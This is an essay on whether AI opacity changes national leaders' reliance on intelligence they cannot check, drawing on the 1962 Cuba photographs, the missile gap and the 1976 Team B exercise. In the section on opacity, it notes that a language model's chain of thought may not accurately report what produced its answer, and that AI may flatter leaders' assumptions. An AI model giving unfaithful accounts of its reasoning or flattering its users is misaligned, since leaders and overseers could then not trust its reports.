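# AI opacity and leaders' dependence on intelligence they cannot verify

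## What can a leader check in an intelligence assessment?

An intelligence assessment is an intelligence service's judgment, based on incomplete and often secret evidence, about something its reader cannot observe directly. Presidents and prime ministers act on these assessments when they order a blockade, decide the size of a missile force or go to war, and they can almost never redo the work themselves. Intelligence services now give parts of that work to AI systems whose reasoning not even the engineers who built them can fully inspect.

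Advice is opaque when its user cannot find out what it is actually based on. According to the continuity argument, leaders could never audit intelligence judgments, so AI opacity adds nothing new in kind. According to the novelty argument, AI's speed, scale and uninspectable reasoning create a new kind of dependence. Both arguments depend partly on what leaders could check before they had AI.

### How an assessment reaches a leader

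*AI and expertise*, an essay that the CIA published in September 2026, describes intelligence as a delegation. William Martin, who wrote it, is the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst. Martin writes that decision-makers hand over their senses and their "sense-making" to a service because they cannot sit in on a foreign government's deliberations or look at an enemy's missiles themselves. The service recruits people with access to those deliberations, photographs the missile sites and intercepts messages. It then processes what it collects, which decision-makers also lack the capacity to do.

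Gathering information is called collection, and making sense of it is called analysis. An analyst compares reports, asks how each source could know what it claims to know, considers rival explanations and writes a judgment. Other agencies then read the draft and raise objections, a stage called coordination. In the United States, the most formal product of this process is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), which gives the intelligence agencies' written judgment on one question and records any disagreements. The last stage is the briefing. For an American president, this has traditionally meant the President's Daily Brief, which consists of a short document and a conversation.

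The leader gets a conclusion and a few supporting sentences. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that the alternative hypotheses an analyst considered and the source biases the analyst weighed "do not travel with the document". Anyone who wants the rest has to ask the agency for it, and has to be someone the agency will answer.

### Four things to check, and who can check them

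Checking an assessment can mean examining its sources, following its reasoning, comparing its conclusion with later events, or looking up how often the adviser has been right before. The leader can attempt each of these in person or leave it to a delegated check, made on the leader's behalf by a body such as a rival agency, a commission or a legislature.

| What to check | The leader in person | A delegated check |
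| --- | --- | --- |
| Sources | Looks at the photograph or asks who reported it | Another agency re-examines the raw material or collects more |
| Reasoning | Questions the briefer | Rival analysts work through the same evidence |
| Conclusion against later events | Waits and sees | A commission compares the assessment with what inspectors found |
| Track record | Remembers who was right last time | A reviewer scores many past judgments |

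A leader can inspect an assessment's sources and reasoning before making a decision. The leader can compare the assessment with events only afterwards, which may be too late to help. A track record is available before the decision, but it concerns other questions, so it helps only if the new question resembles the old ones.

A leader who delegates a check needs no expertise but must trust the checker. The checker also needs access to the underlying material, because a rival agency that cannot see the raw reports, or a commission that cannot get the drafts, is in no better position than the president to check the assessment.

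Later sections apply this grid, starting with three American episodes: the "missile gap" of around 1960, the 1976 exercise in which outside experts known as Team B reworked the CIA's evidence, and the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons. The Cuban missile crisis is a good case to try before those, because it includes a bad assessment and a good one within a month of each other.

### The photographs of Cuba, October 1962

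On 19 September 1962, US intelligence agencies issued a Special National Intelligence Estimate on the Soviet military build-up in Cuba. They judged that Moscow would probably not station offensive missiles there, and they were wrong. Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, traces the mistake to missing photographs and reasoning from precedent. Officials had disagreed about the dangers of flying U-2 spy planes over the island, and by Brenner's count none crossed it for 38 days. Without photographs, analysts relied on the fact that the Soviet Union had never done anything like this before.

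A U-2 flew over western Cuba on 14 October, and its film reached photo interpreters in Washington the following afternoon. It showed long objects under canvas. Sidney Graybeal, a CIA missile specialist who looked at the pictures that day, had no doubt that the objects were offensive missiles and was unsure only of their type. The next morning President Kennedy called in his brother Robert, the attorney general. Robert Kennedy writes in the opening lines of his memoir *Thirteen Days* that the president told him the intelligence community "had become convinced" that there were missiles in Cuba.

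Robert Kennedy then studied the photographs carefully himself, but wrote that he had to take the experts' word for what they showed. He could make out only a field cleared for a farm or the basement of a house, according to the passage reproduced in PhotoQuotations' *Robert Kennedy*. Nearly everyone else at the meeting, including the president, had the same reaction. Days later, after more work had been done on the site, the president thought it looked like a football field.

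Robert Kennedy's memoir needs some care as a source. It was published after his death, and *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) notes that the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen helped put it together and that it has contributed to a heroic picture of Kennedy. But that picture concerns his part in arguing for a blockade, and someone trying to improve his reputation has little reason to invent a story in which he cannot tell a missile site from a farm.

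The top left cell of the grid turns out to be of little use here. Kennedy had the source itself in his hands, which is rare for a leader, but he could not read it. He was better able to check the reasoning. On the White House recording of that day's meeting, he asks how the interpreters know that this is a medium-range missile, and Arthur Lundahl, who ran the interpretation centre, answers that they know by its length. Kennedy could not measure the object, but he could understand why its length mattered, and any other trained interpreter could have measured it again.

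Most of the verification came from checks that the president delegated to others. Navy and Air Force pilots flew in low to photograph the sites. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Photographs That Prevented World War III* describes them flying over the treetops at 550 miles per hour, navigating by map and compass and holding the aircraft steady for the few crucial seconds. Their film was a second source, independent of the first U-2's camera. The assessment could also be checked against events when, on 28 October, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly agreed to take the missiles home. American officials later went through the aerial photographs in a special briefing, whose transcript History in Pieces carries, pointing out individual pieces of equipment and the speed of the build-up between 14 and 28 October. The government was presenting its own evidence, but the briefing showed the pictures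 to people who had played no part in the original judgment.

The reasoning in the September estimate was easy to follow: the Soviets had not done this before, so they probably would not do it now. John McCone, the director of the CIA, understood that reasoning and rejected it. He suspected that the anti-aircraft missiles then arriving in Cuba were there to protect something more valuable, but he had no proof, and the estimate went out without his view. The mistaken argument reached the president even though every cleared reader could inspect it and one very senior reader disputed it, and it stood until photographs showed it was wrong.

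The two judgments took different skills, identifying an object in a photograph and predicting what Khrushchev would dare to do, and a useful track record would have to score them separately. A president who rated "the agencies" by their overall performance on Cuba would have had grounds to distrust the photographs, because the same community had misjudged Khrushchev four weeks earlier.

### What makes an AI system opaque

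The systems at issue here are mostly language models, one type of what Fortune (2024) describes as prediction models trained on vast datasets to generate text, images and other media on demand. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the function gets better at predicting the next fragment of a text. Further training enables the model to answer questions and carry out tasks. To produce an answer, the computer converts the question into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and generates the reply one fragment at a time.

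A developer can print out every weight in an AI model but cannot read the reasons for an answer from the printout. No entry corresponds to "the object is too long to be an anti-aircraft missile". Each weight's contribution depends on the other weights and on the question, so the grounds for a particular answer, if "grounds" is even the right word, are spread across a very large calculation.

Many current language models produce a chain of thought, text in which they work through a problem before answering. It can resemble an analyst's notes, but it is another output of the same calculation as the answer, and it may or may not accurately report what produced that answer. How well it is written doesn't show whether it is accurate. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns analysts that they may give AI-generated assessments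 too much weight because the assessments' coherent explanations and structured arguments mimic human reasoning and sound authoritative.

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in machine learning. An organisation may keep a system secret, the person affected may lack the expertise to understand it, or the process may be too complex for anyone to follow in human terms, even with full access and the right training.

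Secrecy and lack of expertise were both obstacles in October 1962. The public could not see the photographs, and the Kennedys saw them but could not interpret them. Someone with a clearance can help with the first obstacle, and someone with training can help with the second. Complexity, a third obstacle, has no easy remedy. An AI system inside an intelligence agency is likely to be opaque in all three ways, because its data are classified, the politicians who read its output lack the expertise to assess it, and its specialists cannot trace how it reached its answer.

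### What the CIA does with AI

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, gave the agency's fullest public account of its AI use on 9 April 2026. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis said that the CIA had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He said the agency would next add AI "coworkers" to its analysis platforms to draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's standards and flag trends, but not to "do the thinking" for analysts. Ellis expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade, with AI as an "autonomous mission partner".

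Accounts differ on how that first report was produced. Defense One says the agency used AI to generate it. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report written with no human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, summarising Politico, calls it fully autonomous. The ordinary delegated checks were still in place if an analyst reviewed the text before it was distributed, but not otherwise. The wording of the press reports doesn't establish whether an analyst did.

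Drafting and thinking also seem harder to separate than Ellis suggested. Key judgments are the part of an assessment that busy leaders read, and editing a machine's draft of them is a different job for an analyst from writing them from the evidence.

Other uses are already routine. The Cipher Brief reported in June 2026 that a CIA platform called OSIRIS uses language models to summarise large volumes of public information and lets analysts ask questions about it through a chatbot. The National Security Agency automatically identifies speakers and translates across more than 90 languages, so that analysts read only the relevant fraction of the millions of communications it intercepts. In imagery analysis, the field that produced the Cuba photographs, some AI-generated products reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. According to the same account, Ellis said that analysts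 were still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite what AI contributes.

In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, CIA director Ratcliffe (2026) promised "smart risks" and said that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach because none exists. Acquiring a new technology used to take up to 24 months on average, plus at least nine more for a security assessment, and the CIA now aims to complete most acquisitions within six months. Ratcliffe also insisted that only people can decide which path to follow, which leaves open how much those people will know about the advice they receive.

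*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report, produced with the help of AI, that components of a nuclear weapons programme were aboard a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The report circulated across the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, and the military began planning a response. False reports are much older than AI, and one case cannot show that AI makes them more common.

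*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) found that national security decision-makers wanted a high level of assurance about an AI system's performance and security before acting on intelligence it had contributed to. Without a robust assurance process, they generally had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than in its ability to work out causes. The same distinction separates the October photographs, which concerned what was in a field, from the September estimate, which concerned why Moscow would or would not put it there. The study also left intelligence producers to evaluate accuracy and error rates, so for a leader this is a delegated check.

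### The two arguments

The continuity argument, in its strongest form, is that a president who relies on a machine is in the same position as Kennedy, who relied on experts. Kennedy could not read the photographs himself or examine the reasoning of the people who could, but he was right to rely on them because other people could test their work and events would show whether they were correct. A president needs to know how often an adviser is right, and this may be easier to find out about a machine than about a senior analyst, because a machine can be tested on thousands of questions. AI might also make the analysis easier to trace. *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes using it to record each step that the finished document now leaves out.

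No author seems to have made exactly this case about heads of government. Martin's account of delegation supplies the historical premise. The other half comes from the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that critics of algorithms demand a transparency that human decision-makers do not provide either. However, they were writing about automated decisions in general. Brenner, though not enthusiastic about machine judgment, concedes in passing a similar point, that "quirks" and "biases" are tendencies of every informational framework, human or otherwise.

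The novelty argument concerns the interpreters at the same meeting rather than the president. They could explain that they had identified the object by its length, and a second interpreter could have measured it and disagreed. If the adviser is a language model, a specialist sent by the president to check its reasoning may be no more able to do so than the president. On this view, speed and scale worsen the problem, because answers can arrive faster than any rival agency can review them, and one system's mistake can enter many assessments at once.

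In *The Age of AI* (2021), Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher come closest to applying the argument about AI opacity to national leaders. They ask on what basis anyone could override an AI system's recommendation to a commander-in-chief when people may not know what the system calculated. The argument rests on Burrell's category of complexity, though she wrote about machine learning in general, not statecraft. Brenner names speed, scale and complexity as the three dimensions in which AI extends human ability, treating them as strengths before discussing the technology's limits. Yarhi-Milo's *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026) is directly about presidents, but its concern is narrower: AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis".

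The two sides disagree about the right-hand column of the grid, and about whether the people who check intelligence on a leader's behalf can still do so when a machine produces part of the analysis. Neither side's argument depends on presidents ever having been good at checking intelligence themselves.

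## What proved the missile gap wrong?

The people who checked intelligence for Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy took almost four years to correct a very large overestimate of Soviet missile strength. From late 1957, American agencies expected the Soviet Union to build hundreds of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The United States planned to have only 65 by 1961. Politicians and newspapers called the difference the missile gap. In mid-1961, when the agencies had expected the Soviet advantage to be near its peak, the Soviet Union had four launchers.

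### The estimates, 1957 to 1961

The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. Howard Stoertz, a Soviet specialist on the staff that drafted National Intelligence Estimates, reviewed the missile gap in a 1968 paper filed with the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). He thought the worst overestimate came in December 1957, when U.S. intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready for use between mid-1960 and mid-1961.

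The United States counted Soviet missile test flights by radar and found surprisingly few. In November 1958 a panel of outside missile experts expected 20 to 30 more by the following July. When it met again in August 1959, the Soviets had carried out 15. The panel concluded that the Soviets were working at a deliberate pace, according to a history by the CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. The intelligence agencies stopped believing in a crash programme but still expected a large Soviet force.

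The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, which the intelligence agencies approved in February 1960, estimated that the Soviets would have 35 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1960 and 140 to 200 a year later. By August the agencies could no longer agree on a figure. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* set out three possible Soviet programmes, and most agencies picked the one they found most likely. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list the resulting estimates for mid-1961: 50 missiles on launchers from the Army and Navy, 150 from the CIA and 200 from the Air Force.

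In June 1961, the agencies approved the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), which lowered the main estimate to between 50 and 100 Soviet ICBM launchers. The State Department preferred 75 to 125, the Air Force at least 120, and the Army and Navy "a few". On 21 September, the agencies lowered the estimate to between 10 and 25 in the CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Only the Air Force disagreed, estimating about 50.

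| Estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 1960 (NIE 11-8-59) | 35 | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| August 1960 (NIE 11-8-60), Army and Navy | a few | 50 | 200 |
| August 1960, CIA | – | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 35 | 200 | 700 |
| June 1961 (NIE 11-8-61), main estimate | – | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| September 1961 (NIE 11-8/1-61), main estimate | – | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |
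| Number later established | 4 | 4 | 91 |

The bottom row comes from Parkinson and Potter, who relied on later analysis of the whole Soviet programme. Even the September figure was too high, but the accompanying forecast of 75 to 125 launchers in mid-1963 was the first to be correct.

### How analysts reached the large numbers

Sherman Kent, who chaired the board responsible for the estimates, drafted a briefing note in February 1961 that Stoertz later found and attached to the CIA review. Kent was confident about the missile's range, fuel and guidance because the United States had monitored the tests and photographed the test site. But he called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". He wrote that the estimators would have preferred to give no numbers, but the missile was too important for them to refuse.

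Analysts based the missile estimates on assumptions, using a method that Air Force intelligence had already tried on Soviet bombers. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes the method in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint. Air Force analysts worked out the floor space of a Moscow bomber factory, partly from German wartime photographs. They assumed that the factory ran two shifts, that output would rise as fast as it had at American aircraft companies, and that a second factory would follow. They projected about 500 bombers by the early 1960s, roughly the number the Soviets would need according to American targeting studies.

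A CIA team under the economist Edward Proctor found the flaw by reading tail numbers. They saw bombers whose numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was building in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. This finding halved the estimate and undermined the assumptions behind it, but few analysts stopped believing that the Soviets wanted a force big enough to destroy America's. In Kaplan's account, Air Force intelligence essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500.

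Stoertz was less critical of the estimators than Kaplan. He blamed the shock of Sputnik, thin evidence and the demands of defence planners. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since people who must produce a number without evidence will base it on something else. The documents also support Kaplan on one point. In the foreword to the CIA's February 1960 estimate, the agencies wrote that they had based their judgment partly on how many missiles the Soviets would require for various strategic purposes. They were inferring the size of the force partly from its assumed purpose.

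In its June 1961 estimate, the CIA calculated that one large factory could make 10 to 15 missiles a month at its peak, which it would probably have reached by about mid-1960. By mid-1961 it would have made 200 to 300, of which 125 to 200 would be left for military use after tests, space launches and other purposes. Anyone could check this arithmetic, but the analysts had not been able to find the factory. The February 1960 estimate's range of 140 to 200 also rested on hypothetical factories. Parkinson and Potter explain that the low end was the output of one plant and the high end the output of two, so the range was not a margin of error around a measurement.

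Launch sites should have been easier to find than factories, because the missile was so bulky that it had to travel by rail and analysts knew to search along the railways. But the U-2 spy plane, which had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956, had photographed the test ranges and missed most of the areas where missiles might be deployed. Eisenhower halted the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. On 1 May 1960, Soviet forces shot down Francis Gary Powers's U-2 on its way to photograph two suspected ICBM sites, Plesetsk and Yur'ya. Both turned out to be real, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended that day.

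An interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected missile sites and could confirm only the test range. One member, an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), recalls in the NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* that the group got through about six sites a day. Most estimators held that the lack of evidence did not prove there were no missiles. Army intelligence objected, in a footnote to the CIA's August 1960 estimate, that much of the evidence was negative and that setting it aside led to unrealistic overestimates. Roland Inlow of the CIA had calculated that a force of the predicted size might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, who would be hard to hide.

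The Air Force drew the opposite conclusion and treated Soviet secrecy as a sign of how much the missiles mattered. Its intelligence chief conceded in the CIA's June 1961 estimate that some of his suspected sites might prove mistaken, but added that "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them", so photographs showing no missiles at a suspected site could not disprove his position.

The Air Force also stood to gain, because a large Soviet missile force was its best argument for a large American one. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they had the opposite interest, and the CIA and the Air Force discounted their low estimates of Soviet missiles for that reason. Naval intelligence also had a poor record. Kaplan reports that its head had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb. Someone who sensibly ranked the agencies by motive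 and track record could easily have rejected the most accurate estimate.

### The British estimates

British intelligence estimated Soviet ICBM numbers more accurately than American intelligence did, using very similar raw material, much of it probably the same. The evidence from Soviet test flights was not enough to determine the total, and the estimates differed mainly because British and American analysts made different assumptions about the Soviet Union.

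The British did not have a better method, though. For most of the period their estimates of medium-range missiles, the ones that threatened Britain itself, were relatively poor. The American estimates were better, at least for a time. In September 1961, when the Americans sharply cut their ICBM figure, they kept their estimate of 250 to 300 medium-range launchers almost unchanged because new information supported it. They predicted that medium- and intermediate-range forces would level off at 350 to 450. A few years later the CIA's *National Intelligence Estimate* on the subject put the number of identified launch positions at about 675 and admitted difficulty in understanding why the Soviets had built so many.

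Both services made assumptions that worked for one missile and failed for another. Neither president could have noticed this by reading an American estimate closely, because seeing it requires comparing two estimates made from the same evidence.

### What Eisenhower and Kennedy could check

When talk of a missile gap spread in 1958, Eisenhower asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had happened to the bomber gap. Goodpaster read the old estimates, talked to intelligence officers and reported that the estimates had assumed a second bomber factory that nobody had built. Kaplan writes that this made Eisenhower feel secure in resisting the new alarm. Eisenhower had delegated a check of the estimators' track record, and it was a good check because the new question closely resembled the old one and the same people were answering it in the same way. But the check could not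 establish how many missiles the Soviet Union had. Eisenhower also knew about the U-2, but its photographs had not shown the number either.

In August 1958, Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former Air Force secretary, passed on a claim that the CIA was hiding Soviet missile tests from its own director, Allen Dulles. The claim came from Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the manufacturer of America's Atlas ICBM. Dulles had it investigated, and the count of Soviet tests stayed at six. Lanphier objected that the agencies were predicting 100 Soviet ICBMs within a year or two, yet in his company's experience a missile needed at least 20 tests before anyone could rely on it. He was right that the test count and the prediction could not both be correct. Over the following months, Dulles's staff reluctantly concluded that the prediction was wrong.

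Eisenhower could not explain any of this in public without revealing the U-2. Congress knew nothing about the flights or about how widely the agencies disagreed, and most of the Democrats who attacked him had heard only the Air Force's figures. Strategists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, were also unaware that some agencies were predicting 50 Soviet missiles. They thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against an attack with 150 or 250.

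When the administration lowered its figures, senators suspected a trick. The defence secretary, Thomas Gates, had said in January 1960 that the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. Dulles insisted to a Senate hearing that the drop also reflected better evidence. The senators could not tell how much of it came from new evidence and how much from the change in what was being estimated. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that even when a range of estimates is honest, politicians can quote whichever end suits them.

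Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. Day reports in *Of myths and missiles* that a letter shows he received a detailed intelligence briefing during the campaign that covered the gap. The briefing could not have settled whether the gap existed, because the CIA itself still expected 150 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The NSA analyst remembers that, around the time of Kennedy's inauguration, the agencies could have told him there was no gap. This seems inconsistent with their estimate of 50 to 100 launchers the following June. The analyst may be confusing the working group's failure to find any sites with what the agencies as a whole were prepared to conclude from it. In 1963 Kennedy was still asking his national security adviser for a study of what had gone wrong.

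### How Corona and other sources settled it

Corona was a secret satellite that photographed the Soviet Union from orbit and sent the film back to Earth. After a long run of failures, it succeeded in August 1960, and that one flight produced more usable photography of the country than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were much less sharp than a U-2's, but for this problem coverage mattered more than sharpness, because analysts had to look at most of a very large territory to show that missiles were absent from it.

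The first film contained no direct evidence about ICBMs. The next successful mission, in December, photographed the site at Plesetsk. By the summer of 1961 the interpreters knew from the test ranges what a launch site looked like from above, and they could rule out many of the suspected locations. In the CIA's September 1961 estimate the agencies claimed good coverage of more than half the area where ICBMs were most likely to be. They listed five confirmed or possible complexes, two of which nobody had suspected before. The agencies set the top of their range at 25 partly because there might be others like those two.

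Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, told his British and American handlers in the spring of 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev was bluffing. The agencies put what was almost certainly his report in a footnote to the June estimate, where unnamed Soviet officers dismiss the supposed hundreds of ICBMs as "idle talk". The agencies did not throw out the estimate on one man's word alone, and they were probably right not to.

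The analysts also learned why there were so few missiles. In October 1960 a rocket exploded at the test range and killed the commander of the Soviet missile forces. Evidence from the following months showed that the rocket was a new type of ICBM, smaller and easier to fuel than the first. The agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a handful of the cumbersome first model and wait for its successors. This conclusion gave the analysts a reason to expect photographs that showed no missiles.

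Corona could correct the estimate because its photographs did not depend on the assumptions behind the estimate. The camera would have recorded 200 launchers as readily as four, whatever anyone believed about factory shifts or Soviet ambitions. Every cleared expert had been able to examine the reasoning since 1957. Some found its weak points, but they could not persuade the others until there was new evidence.

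The missile gap is good evidence for the continuity argument, since neither president could audit the estimates and new photographs corrected them anyway. A satellite photograph would refute an AI system's estimate of 200 launchers just as well, even if no one could follow how the system reached it.

Yet the disagreement between the agencies, unlike a photograph, showed anyone who could read the estimate in August 1960 that nobody knew the answer. In 1957 the CIA and the Air Force had agreed on 500, but this was less reassuring than it seemed because they shared the assumption behind it. The dissenters also gave their reasons. The Army disagreed about the meaning of negative evidence, which wider photographic coverage could test, and the Air Force disagreed about Soviet aims. If an AI system produced the figure of 200 and nobody could find out what it had assumed, a president could still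 send up a satellite, but analysts would find it harder to say what the satellite should look for.

Correcting the estimate also took nearly four years, and the United States had that time only because the agencies kept predicting that the danger was a year or two away.

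## Did outside experts make better auditors in 1976?

American intelligence agencies counted far too many Soviet missiles in the late 1950s, then predicted too few for much of the 1960s. In October 1964 they expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 ICBMs by mid-1970. It had 1,371, according to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. The estimators wrote in 1965 that Moscow wanted "a satisfactory deterrent", meaning a force large enough to discourage an attack. They reasoned partly from an assumed Soviet purpose, as they had during the missile gap, but this time they assumed one that was too modest.

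These misses gave the CIA's critics a real grievance. In 1976 President Ford's administration let a group of them, who became known as Team B, see the secret evidence and write a rival estimate, which no outside critic had been able to do during the missile gap. This delegated check went much further than Goodpaster's review of the old bomber estimates, because Team B could examine both the sources and the reasoning.

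### Why Bush agreed to what Colby had resisted

The idea came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, prominent outsiders who reported to the president on the quality of intelligence. Its members thought the estimates understated Soviet progress. At a meeting with Ford in August 1975, one of them, John Foster, proposed that two teams analyse important questions independently, since the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency did not really compete. Henry Kissinger, who had prepared Ford for the meeting that morning, thought the board was overdoing its complaint a bit but agreed that the estimates could be improved, according to a note in the U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*.

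William Colby, the director of the CIA, doubted that an ad hoc group could produce a more thorough assessment than the agencies could. He suggested, with the unanimous support of the agencies' heads, that the board first examine the estimate the agencies were writing. The board found weaknesses in it and in April 1976 asked again for an ad hoc group. By then Ford had replaced Colby with George H. W. Bush, who agreed.

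Accounts of Bush's motives differ. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan called the decision courageous. *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*, a critical opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, says he caved in to pressure from Ford. The Los Angeles Times (1993) pointed out that Ford faced a strong election-year challenge from the right of his own party. The CIA had also embarrassed itself in May 1976 by doubling its estimate of Soviet defence spending while its count of Soviet weapons stayed the same. On 26 May Bush approved draft rules for the experiment with the words "let her fly".

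### The rules and the members

In *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board*, the board's new chairman, Cherne, set out twelve rules that a CIA official had drafted for him. The agencies' own analysts, whom he called the A Team, would write their annual estimate of Soviet intercontinental forces as usual. Three B Teams would each take one question: low-altitude air defence, the accuracy of Soviet missiles, or Soviet strategic objectives. They would see all the information the A Team had and finish their drafts at the same time. The two sides would then read each other's drafts, meet, revise and write comments on the results.

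Cherne insisted twice that the discussions were not meant to produce a compromise. The director would issue the official estimate, and selected readers would also receive a volume with the rival papers and the comments. Under the rules, nobody was responsible for deciding who was right. At the end, a panel of senior civilian and military readers was supposed to review the experiment and critique its results, but Ford lost the November election, and his successor, Jimmy Carter, abolished the advisory board.

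Board members helped to choose the panels. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on Soviet objectives, which had four other members and five advisers, including Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz. Not all were outsiders, since Wolfowitz worked for the government's arms control agency and another adviser was a serving Air Force general. The panel openly said in its declassified report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), that the organisers had deliberately picked people "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat" than the agencies did.

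The panel first met on 18 August, according to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976). Its members had twelve weeks at most and called that clearly insufficient to digest the evidence and write a report. The experts who briefed them included Sherman Kent, who had supervised the missile-gap estimates, and George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence and one of the most alarmed officials in Washington.

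Once the drafts were ready, the two sides met formally three times. The fullest official account is in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). The two technical panels had a substantive exchange with the agencies' analysts. The meeting on objectives went badly, partly because the agencies sent fairly junior specialists to argue with famous and articulate opponents.

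### The technical panels

The air-defence panel studied how well the Soviet Union could stop aircraft flying at low altitude, which was how American bombers planned to get through. The senators' public summary does not describe the panel's findings separately from those of the accuracy panel. The senators judged that both panels had clearly been constructive and considered their work the most rewarding part of the exercise.

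Much more is now known about missile accuracy because Soviet records have become available. Analysts measure accuracy by the radius of the circle within which half of a missile's warheads would land. In 1974 the agencies estimated this radius at no better than about 470 metres for the newest Soviet missiles, which carried several warheads each. The panel argued that the missiles were more accurate, and the agencies at first resisted, but after 1976 they generally assumed about 400 metres. According to the Soviet documents examined in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008), the true figure was 650 to 700 metres.

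The official estimate of miss distance was already wrong before the panel met, and the revision made it worse. A warhead has to land very close to a buried missile silo to destroy it, and on a common measure its ability to do so is inversely proportional to the square of its miss distance. Revising the estimate from 470 to 400 metres therefore raised the apparent threat to American silos by about 38 per cent, when the correct figure would have cut it roughly in half.

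Podvig considers the revision minor in itself but important in combination with what followed. When the Soviets began testing improved missiles in 1977, American intelligence estimated the missiles' accuracy at 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners' own figure was 350 to 400. In 1981 the agencies reported that a Soviet first strike could destroy 75 to 80 per cent of America's Minuteman silos. Podvig calculates that the Soviets barely reached that capability in 1991. It is unclear how much of this to blame on Team B, since Garthoff believes the later changes in the estimates came from new evidence rather than the panel's arguments.

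The senators had praised how the technical panels worked. The discussion was civil and expert and dealt with a measurable quantity, but at least on accuracy it moved the official number in the wrong direction.

### What Pipes's panel found

The panel on objectives argued that the agencies had misunderstood why the Soviet Union was building so many weapons. It said analysts had relied on satellites and radio intercepts, neglected what Soviet officers and politicians wrote, and filled the gap by assuming that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. The panel called this assumption mirror-imaging and described it as "perhaps the single gravest cause of the misunderstanding of Soviet strategic objectives".

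The panel's main example was nuclear deterrence. Many Americans regarded a nuclear war as mutual suicide, so they expected Moscow to want only enough missiles to deter an attack. The panel believed that Soviet leaders were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, and cited shelters for the population, hundreds of hardened command posts and the size of the missile programme. It saw "global Soviet hegemony" as their ultimate aim and warned that the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

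Two passages in the report have become the standard evidence against it. One concerns the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber whose range the agencies were arguing about. The Soviets had a little over 20 in service. The panel forecast "perhaps 500 aircraft off the line by early 1984" and thought that expanding the factory might allow even more. Air Force analysts had once reached the same figure for heavy bombers, also partly from the size of a factory. By 1984 the Soviet Union had 235 Backfires, according to Garthoff. It had been adding about 30 a year, but the forecast required nearly 70. The Space Review puts total production at almost 500, so the Soviets built about as many as the panel expected, but much later.

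The panel was more careful about what the bomber was for. It listed the evidence that the Soviets meant to use it only against Europe and China: they had few tanker aircraft, rarely practised refuelling and mostly flew short missions. It then argued that an aircraft that could be refuelled could also reach the United States, and that the Americans counted a bomber with a shorter range as strategic. That was a reasonable point about capability, but it did not show what the Soviets intended.

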